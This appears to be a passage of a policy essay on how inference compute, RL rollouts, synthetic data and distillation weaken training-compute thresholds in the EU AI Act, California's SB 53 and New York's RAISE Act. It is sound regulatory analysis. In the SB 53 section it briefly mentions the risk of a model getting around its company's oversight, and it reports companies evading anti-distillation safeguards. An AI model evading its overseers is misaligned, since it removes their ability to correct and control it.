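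The newest estimate comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the 2025 draft treaty. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is nearer 1.2. On a test of reasoning over long documents, a similar reduction in training compute required about ten times as many tokens.

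The data behind these figures are limited. Most companies don't disclose training compute, so many values are estimates, and the tests are weighted towards science and questions with checkable answers. Ruiloba Portilla also looked only at single runs, which leaves out any gains from repeated attempts and filtering.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same date, which allows a closer comparison. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model catches up on easier tasks and falls further behind on harder ones, which is roughly what Snell and colleagues found with much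 older models.

### From 10^24 to 10^27

Ord's example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27, works only if 10,000 times as much inference compute makes up for 1,000 times less training compute. Ord also gives a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. The table applies each estimate four times to cover the 10,000-fold increase in inference.

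| Estimate | Worth of 10 times the inference | Worth of 10,000 times the inference | A 10^24 model then performs like one trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, low end | 3 times the training | 81 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, checkable tasks | 3.2 times | 100 times | 10^26 FLOP |
| Ord, rule of thumb | 5 times | 630 times | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 5.2 times | 720 times | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
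| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 7.3 times | 2,900 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Ord, high end | 10 times | 10,000 times | 10^28 FLOP |

The example is within Ord's range. Ord's rule of thumb falls a little short of it and would require about 19,000 times the inference, but the difference is negligible given how rough the estimates are.

The bigger assumption is that the rate stays the same over all four steps. Ruiloba Portilla's figure covers only one step, from 10^25 FLOP of training down to 10^24. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes the trade as working only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's ceiling of two or three orders of magnitude for ordinary tasks, a thousandfold saving would be at or beyond the limit of what is possible.

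It is hard to say whether a plateau comes first. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off among the models released in every half-year, and counts this against the example. But those scores are averages over different models, which are weaker evidence than one model's scores levelling off as its budget grows. The number of tokens at which scores peaked has also mostly risen over time. Ord observes that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. Those are also different models, so the comparison shows that a system can make use of that much compute, but not how much training the extra compute replaces.

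A smaller saving is easier to believe. Ansari writes that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. Ansari offers no measurement, but by Ord's rule of thumb this would take about 700 times as much inference, which is within the range developers already use. It would also move the training compute from above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to below it.

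Caparelli Piochi gives DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as a real example. It matched o1's reported performance, so a model under the EU's threshold could match one of the leading models of its day. It's less clear how much of this was due to inference, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

### What the extra inference costs

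Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP, as in Ord's example. The model then uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A task that uses ten thousand times as much takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and at 20% of that speed the task takes 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. If an H100 rents for, say, $3 an hour, the task costs less than $10.

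A million such tasks a day would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP daily, twice the compute used to train the model. One H100 at 20% utilisation performs about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so the service would need about 116,000 H100s, compared with 12 if it gave ordinary 1,000-token answers.

These figures are simplified. A model this size does not normally fit in one H100's memory, so several chips would share the work and finish sooner, using about the same number of chip-hours. The calculation leaves out the compute for reading the question, checking the answers and relating tokens to each other in long texts, so it is more accurate for 10,000 separate short attempts than for one very long chain of thought. It also ignores peaks in demand. Utilisation could be well above or below 20%, depending mostly on how fast the chips can read the weights from memory. Using a smaller model would reduce the number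 of chips the most. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on ten times as much data, would also have taken 10^24 FLOP to train and would need a tenth as many chips to run.

For a few hard tasks, then, cost is not much of an obstacle. Ten H100s could work through a thousand such tasks in 12 days. Even at Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for checkable tasks, where cutting training compute a thousandfold takes a million times the inference compute, one task would use about 280 chip-hours and cost under $1,000. It is less certain that so much inference compute would still improve the model's results.

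When a model serves many users, relying on extra inference can take more total compute than training a larger model. By the Chinchilla rule, the best model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have about 3 trillion parameters. A 1,000-token answer from it would take around 6 × 10^15 FLOP, about a 300th of what the smaller model needs for the same result. Because the large model takes much more compute to train, the smaller one uses less in total until each has done about 500 million tasks. A product with 100 million users would reach that point after five tasks per user.

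Extra inference can at least be kept for the tasks that need it, while Ord points out that a larger training run raises the cost of every answer.

### Whether thresholds still pick out the right models

Extra inference also helps better-trained models, so the ranking of models may stay the same even as all of them improve. The two gpt-oss models fit this pattern, and in Ruiloba Portilla's wider data the models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. A stable ranking is enough for a regulator who wants to find the most capable models, but it does not help one who worries about a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended network, because a model can pass that level without moving up the ranking.

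Defenders of thresholds can also point out that inference does little for a model without the right training. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. A threshold can count post-training compute, but a small amount of post-training will not push a model over a threshold set with pre-training in mind. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* says that developers needed little compute for post-training at first. Some developers now use far more. According to Ord, xAI's Grok 4 took about 10^26 FLOP of post-training, roughly as much as its pre-training. The 2025 draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

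Relying on extra inference also reduces the number of copies of a model that can run at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it at once. Ord calculates that if the ability comes from 100 times more inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at a time. With 10,000 times more, a million copies become 100. This weakens any effect that depends on running many copies, such as replacing a large workforce. Ord thinks it might even lead to a period when AI systems of human ability cost more than human workers, which would let governments and safety researchers study the systems before they had much effect.

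Epoch AI estimates that as many as 2 billion AI agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. Even if each agent needed 10,000 times more compute, the same total compute could still run 200,000 of them.

Some harms also need very few copies of a model. Ord's example is a thief who has stolen a model's weights and wants help with a chemical or biological weapon. The thief has no customers to serve and can put all the available compute into a few questions, so more models become good enough. An attacker who finds one serious flaw in a widely used program can exploit it on every computer that runs the program.

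I would expect this argument to be stronger for hacking than for biology.

An attacker can try an exploit on a copy of the target and see within seconds whether it works, so thousands of attempts are useful. AISI's finding that success on cyber tasks was still rising at 100 million tokens is consistent with this. Someone with a thousand candidate recipes for a pathogen has no comparable test, and would need a laboratory and a lot of time to find out which, if any, was right. The studies described here include no similar result for that kind of task.

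### Falling prices

Calculations of cost go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

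Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla's median for a broad index of tests is 73-fold, but a weighted average of the same data gives 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether it includes one group of results that o1's very high price distorts.

A 10,000-fold increase in cost would be offset in about three and a half years if costs fell 13-fold a year, and in just under six years if they fell 5-fold a year. A limit on spending per task would weaken at about the same rate. A limit in FLOP would probably last longer, because costs are falling partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins, which don't change how much computation a task needs. Even so, if the compute needed for a given result fell 5-fold a year, a cap set at a tenth of today's requirement would stop blocking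 that result after about 17 months.

A limit on tokens could fail sooner. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

These trends occurred while training was unrestricted, and a strict treaty would probably slow them. Epoch AI attributes part of the fall in costs to newly trained models, including small ones that imitate larger ones and models that have learned to reason more briefly. Better chips and better software for running models would continue to lower costs under a training limit. Rules like the EU's, which impose duties above a compute threshold but don't forbid training, would not slow the fall in the same way.

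The supply of chips is growing as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a limit based on arithmetic speed alone would not include.

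## How inference becomes part of training

A developer can keep the text that a model produces and train on it. A data centre that only runs models, without changing their weights, can therefore supply much of what another data centre needs to train a better model. The running model can generate attempts for reinforcement learning, write new training data, or use a lot of compute to produce answers that a model using less compute learns to imitate. It can also do some of an AI researcher's work.

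### Attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on a language model runs in a loop. One group of chips uses the current model to generate several attempts, say 16, at each problem in a set. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong. A second group of chips adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, then sends the new weights to the first group for the next round. The first group does only inference, the same kind of work that chips do when they run a chatbot.

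Generating more attempts helps most on hard problems. In a common version of the method, the developer compares each attempt with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of 16, but in fewer than 1% of groups of 500.

By the rules of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If a developer generates n tokens for every token used in training, generation's share of the arithmetic is

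2n / (2n + 6) = n / (n + 3)

This comes to 25% if the developer trains on every attempt, and 77% if the developer throws away nine in ten.

The few published figures are near the top of that range. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, reported using about 4.5 times as much compute for generation as for training on INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model it released in May 2025, which puts generation at about 82% of the total. The developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source program for this kind of training, put generation at 80% of the running time. Generation's share of the FLOP is usually smaller than its share of the time, because generation involves waiting for memory.

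### Spreading the work over distant machines

Chips that pre-train a model together normally have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of INTELLECT-2, each set of corrections is about 64 gigabytes. Developers therefore place the chips close together and link them with very fast connections.

Chips that generate attempts hardly need to communicate with each other. They need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, and they send back text. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to only a few hundred megabytes. Prime Intellect used this to let outsiders in different countries contribute chips over the internet. Sending out a new copy of the weights took about 14 minutes on average, and the chips kept working with the old copy in the meantime. In Prime Intellect's tests, attempts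 from weights up to four steps out of date were about as useful as fresh ones. Because it could not trust every contributor, Prime Intellect also built a program to check that the attempts came from the right model.

INTELLECT-2 shows that this can be done, but the gain in ability was small. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 76.6% to 78.8%. The company trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips, which suggests that one cluster is still more convenient when a developer can get it.

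Ord points out that inference is easier to divide between sites than training, which makes it harder for governments to keep track of frontier models by watching the largest data centres. Ord is writing about deployed models, but the same applies to inference during training. An inspector who found only the chips that updated INTELLECT-2's weights would have seen less than a fifth of the compute.

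### Writing new training data

Developers can also use a model's output to pre-train its successor. Ord thinks this could help with a shortage of high-quality text. The web holds about 30 times as many unused tokens as GPT-4's pre-training used, but much of that text is low quality. Court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team turned to LibGen, a pirate library of books, because it could not otherwise reach GPT-4's level.

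Mathematics and programming suit this method best. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, a checker tests them, and the developer adds the best to the training data. For essays, a model could write many drafts and edit them over several rounds, and the developer could keep those that score highest for originality and accuracy. A model can also grade existing documents so that the developer can drop the worst.

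Selecting which outputs to train on is essential. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains indiscriminately on the previous one's output, rare facts and phrasings disappear and quality eventually collapses. A proof checker prevents some of this by adding information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts were correct, while a model that grades its own essays adds less information.

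Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth to train a new model of the same size. Writing the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on the trillion kept takes 6 × 10^23, so more than three-quarters of the compute goes into running the first model. Ord reads the EU's threshold as counting such compute. The new model still has to go through a large pre-training run, so synthetic data alone does not get a developer around a limit on training, but it lets the developer get more out of the training that the limit allows.

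### Distilling expensive answers

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, or of the same model given more compute. It can shift the work of extra inference from the user to the developer. Suppose a model answers best when it makes 64 attempts at a question and takes a majority vote. The developer does this for a million questions and trains the model to give the winning answer on its first attempt. If training on an answer takes three times as much compute as writing it, the whole process uses as much compute as 67 million attempts. If the trained model kept the entire improvement, users would save 63 attempts per question, and these savings would equal the compute used for distillation after about 1.1 million questions.

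In January 2025, DeepSeek gave one of the clearest demonstrations of how inference becomes part of training. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and trained several smaller models on them. One, with 7 billion parameters, then solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek also compared this method, called distillation, with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47% of the same problems after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's solutions.

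If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 7-billion-parameter model on them took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP per pass. That is about a six-hundredth of the 2025 draft treaty's limit on post-training, and one A100 at top speed could do it in about a week. Distillation like this can spread an ability to models far below any threshold.

Distillation does not create the ability, however, because R1 already had it. Distillation advances the frontier only when the teacher is the best available model, improved further by extra inference. The developer can then give the new model extra inference and repeat the process.

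### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is the best-known example of this cycle. Ord calls the cycle's two steps amplification, in which extra inference makes the model stronger, and distillation, in which a new model learns to match that strength without the extra inference.

The program began with a randomly initialised network. Given a board position, the network estimated how good each move was and how likely the current player was to win. For amplification, a tree search used the network to look ahead, running it more than a thousand times before each move. The search usually found a better move than the network did alone. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games against itself using this search. For distillation, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

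After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates that this took about 1,160 rounds. The larger network reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

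Almost all of the compute went into inference. DeepMind's paper gives 1,600 search steps per move and 3.1 million training batches of 2,048 positions each. If games averaged 200 moves, the program ran the network about 9 trillion times to play them. Training the network took the equivalent of about 19 billion runs, counting each backward pass as two. Inference therefore used nearly 500 times as much compute as training.

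Distillation captured only part of the improvement. Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. That rating implies it would win about one game in 50 against the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero still needed inference during the game to play far above human level.

### Whether the cycle works for language models

In Go, as in Hex, the winner can be determined with certainty, so a search can keep finding better moves long after the program has passed every human player. Most uses of a language model lack such a test. Ord also lists practical ways the cycle could fail: it might level off quickly, need a larger model at each round, or take years of engineering. In October 2025 Ord had not seen any developer make the cycle work for language models, and considered that a reason for doubt.

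By late 2026 developers had made parts of the cycle work. The closest match to AlphaGo Zero is DeepMind's AlphaProof, a formal mathematics system announced in 2024, before Ord's report. It searches for proofs in Lean and trains on those that the checker accepts. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean determines whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game, so AlphaProof's success is little evidence about subjects without a checker.

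DeepSeek completed roughly one round of this cycle with a general model. It trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning, had it write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, and used them to retrain the original base model before another stage of reinforcement learning. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. Even ordinary reinforcement learning is a weak form of the cycle, since the model makes many attempts and the developer trains it on the ones that worked.

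A language-model equivalent of AlphaGo Zero would improve in each of many rounds and keep much of the improvement when it answered quickly. No developer appears to have published such a result for a general model. This is only weak evidence that none has achieved it, because companies keep their training methods secret. Ord warns that a company could make its internal models much more capable this way before outsiders knew.

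### Learning from a rival's answers

The teacher can also belong to someone else. A company that sells access to a model sells the model's outputs, and a customer can train on them, though the terms of service usually forbid it. The customer gets some of the benefit of the seller's training run without repeating it.

American companies say this happens on a large scale. OpenAI has accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic has linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to the same company (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). That is nearly 30 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models. If each exchange held 1,000 tokens, training on all of them would take about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP for a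 model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, or about a seventh of the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

OpenAI also said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI does not show users in full. DeepSeek's results suggest why another developer would want the full chain of thought. DeepSeek had trained its small models on complete solutions, including all the steps.

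OpenAI and Anthropic have since made their models harder to copy, which has apparently slowed Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), based on unnamed sources, says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards. A source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work too. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. A new US rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could delay both companies further.

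If the sources are right, answers from rivals' models helped these companies a good deal. It is hard to say how much, because GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous release, and an increase that large could cause delays by itself. Moonshot's move to other suppliers also suggests that safeguards work poorly unless every company with a strong model adopts them.

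### Models that do AI research

Models also help build their successors by doing research, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI had some part in more than 90% of the research but did not work fully autonomously in any of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

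Anthropic has not said how much compute those agents used. If each wrote 41 tokens a second, like the agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and the model used a trillion parameters per token, together they would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. In seven weeks that would add up to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a training run.

The 26% figure shows that inference has become a substantial part of the work of making models, but not how much of the next model's ability comes from that inference. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and a quarter of the work could produce much more or much less than a quarter of the progress. Part of the rise is probably also due to better models, which came from training as well as inference.

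METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work, using internal data and staff interviews, to assess the speed of progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

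The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. The speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

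Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes the 80%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. To double the rate of progress, labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold if compute for experiments stayed the same, but only double if compute doubled too. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half.

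This matters for a limit on training because agents cannot replace experiments just by thinking for longer. In Greenblatt's formula, progress is about 3.5 times faster with ten times the labour and no extra compute, and about 13 times faster with a hundred times the labour. These gains are still large, if the formula holds that far. Tadepalli concludes that the results favour rules that restrict research compute. But many experiments are small training runs, which a limit on only large runs would not cover.

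## What laws based on training compute count and leave out

Developers use so much inference in making models that a FLOP threshold means little unless the law specifies which operations count. The main thresholds in force at the end of 2026 are the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP, and California's, at 10^26. Neither counts the compute customers use to run a finished model. The two laws differ in how they treat inference during development and in what a regulator can do about a capable model below the threshold.

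### What counts towards the European threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text as of July 2026), a model is presumed to belong in that class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

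Under Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, the "cumulative" total covers computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This leaves out all the computation users need to run the model after release, whether a question takes 500 tokens or five billion.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission applies this to particular uses of compute:

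| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including text the provider throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges or starts from | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts | No |
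| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |

The compute used to generate discarded text counts because the provider had to generate that text to find the good text. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The Commission does not mention reinforcement-learning attempts by name, but the same rule seems to cover them because they are also private outputs that a developer generates, sorts and trains on. If so, the four-fifths of INTELLECT-2's reinforcement-learning compute that went into generating attempts would count in full.

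The exception for public data can greatly change how much compute a developer reports. In the earlier example of synthetic data, generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on the part worth keeping takes 6 × 10^23. A developer who generates the text and keeps it private reports the sum, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while one who finds the same text on a public website reports only 6 × 10^23 for an identical model. The Commission makes this exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

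Distillation leaves a similar gap. The training compute counted for DeepSeek's small models would include what R1 used to write their 800,000 examples, but not what was used to train R1 to reason.

The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether compute used by AI research agents counts as training compute. They exempt exploratory research that leads to better training methods, on the ground that it helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". That reasoning is weaker when agents read the results and write the next version of the training code themselves, so the general rule would seem to include their compute. The amounts could matter, since on the rough assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would use 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks.

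### When the European duties begin

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life, because training after release adds to it. Estimates may be off by 30%, so when a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

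The provider may argue, for instance with test results, that a model above the threshold is less capable than would be expected from its training compute. The provider bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on its own safeguards to claim an exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines could be imposed from 2 August 2026, while providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

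### Whether the Act is silent on inference

Ansari lists the AI Act as "silent" on inference. Ord notes that the Act's Code of Practice, a detailed set of measures that providers can follow to show they comply, requires developers to account for inference compute. Both are right because they describe different stages. No amount of inference after release can push a model over the threshold. But once a model is over it, a provider that follows the Code has to consider what the model can do with a large inference budget.

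Other parts of the Code deal with running models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes measures under which a provider must describe how it uses a model, including to develop other models, and may go ahead with that use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Providers can choose not to follow the Code, but must then show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

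"Silent" therefore fits the trigger for the duties but is too strong for the duties themselves. Ansari is mainly concerned with the trigger, and cites an earlier paper by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos that describes four ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more inference than usual. The Commission's counting rules deal with most of the first three when one company does all the work, because the total includes the compute used to produce inherited weights. The rules don't address extra inference.

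Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, none of which changes when someone runs the model for longer. A later criterion, which covers autonomy and use of tools, is more useful here, and the European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that either can be decisive.

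A model with "high-impact capabilities" legally belongs in the systemic-risk class however little compute was used to train it. But only the compute thresholds currently trigger a duty to notify the Commission, so a provider below them doesn't have to report the model, and the Commission has to find it some other way. The capabilities it then finds may depend on how many tokens its testers let the model use.

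Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that became dangerous through extra inference might therefore not qualify on capability if it was still less capable than the most advanced models.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. For reinforcement learning, it presumably includes generating the attempts the model learns from. It is less clear whether the total includes generating synthetic data, which the definition does not mention. A developer could argue that the computing an older model used to write the data was not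 part of the new model's training run, so the same project might have a larger total under EU law than under California's.

In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. When it releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's law therefore also covers the running of models, but only models that are already over the threshold.

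California has no equivalent to designation. Ord notes that the EU could move to capability thresholds under its existing Act, but that California could not do so under SB 53. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though it can only recommend changes. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour definitions based on a planned amount of training over ones that depend on how customers later run the model.

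New York at first took a different approach to distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those using more than $5 million of compute. The $5 million threshold would still have excluded a model like DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter one, since training it on R1's solutions took roughly as much compute as one chip provides in a week. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

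The 10^26 figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies had to report training above that amount to the federal government, including planned training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Ansari lists the order, too, as not addressing inference, which is accurate for those thresholds. But the order also had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters, which started at 10^20 operations per second. At top speed, a cluster that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, and it could just as well be used to run models for that time.

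### Models that stay inside a company

Companies often use their best models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and that automation is most likely to happen in a company's own research department.

Ord's warning about companies improving their models in secret depends partly on the view that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues that the Act probably covers most internal use, but calls the question open.

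Pistillo's argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. The Act applies to AI systems that a company "puts into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. A model is of little use for research until software connects it to tools, files and computing power, and it is then part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. If staff in a company's Paris office use an internal coding agent, the model behind it would be covered.

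Several passages support the opposite reading. The Act applies to general-purpose models when companies place them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Recital 97 itself exempts purely internal processes, as long as they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines take a middle position, treating internal use as market placement when it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union.

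AI research raises a further problem because the Act exempts systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes product development from scientific research, defined as controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, a small model that researchers build to study deception would be exempt, but agents that improve a company's training methods would not.

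Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a new learning method can start as science and then be used in the next product.

Where a company uses its system may matter more than any of this. If an American company's agents and researchers all work in California, the company is not putting a system into service in the Union. The Act can still apply if people in the Union use the system's output, for example when the company shares research results with its European staff. But a company could avoid having its output used there.

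Ord's reading therefore seems too narrow for a model that helps run a European service, but about right for a research model that stays in California with all its outputs. It also needs a qualification for models that a company intends to sell in Europe, because the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

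SB 53 avoids most of this argument by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send a summary of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns little from them.

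### A small model with a large inference budget

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and lets customers use 10,000 times the usual compute on a hard task. The European Commission normally regards a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so in the EU the company has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it can skip much of the documentation. It does not have to test for dangerous abilities unless the model matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

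The model's training compute is 1% of California's threshold, so SB 53 does not apply to it. Even a company that also makes frontier models is encouraged, but not required, to report a serious incident involving a smaller model.

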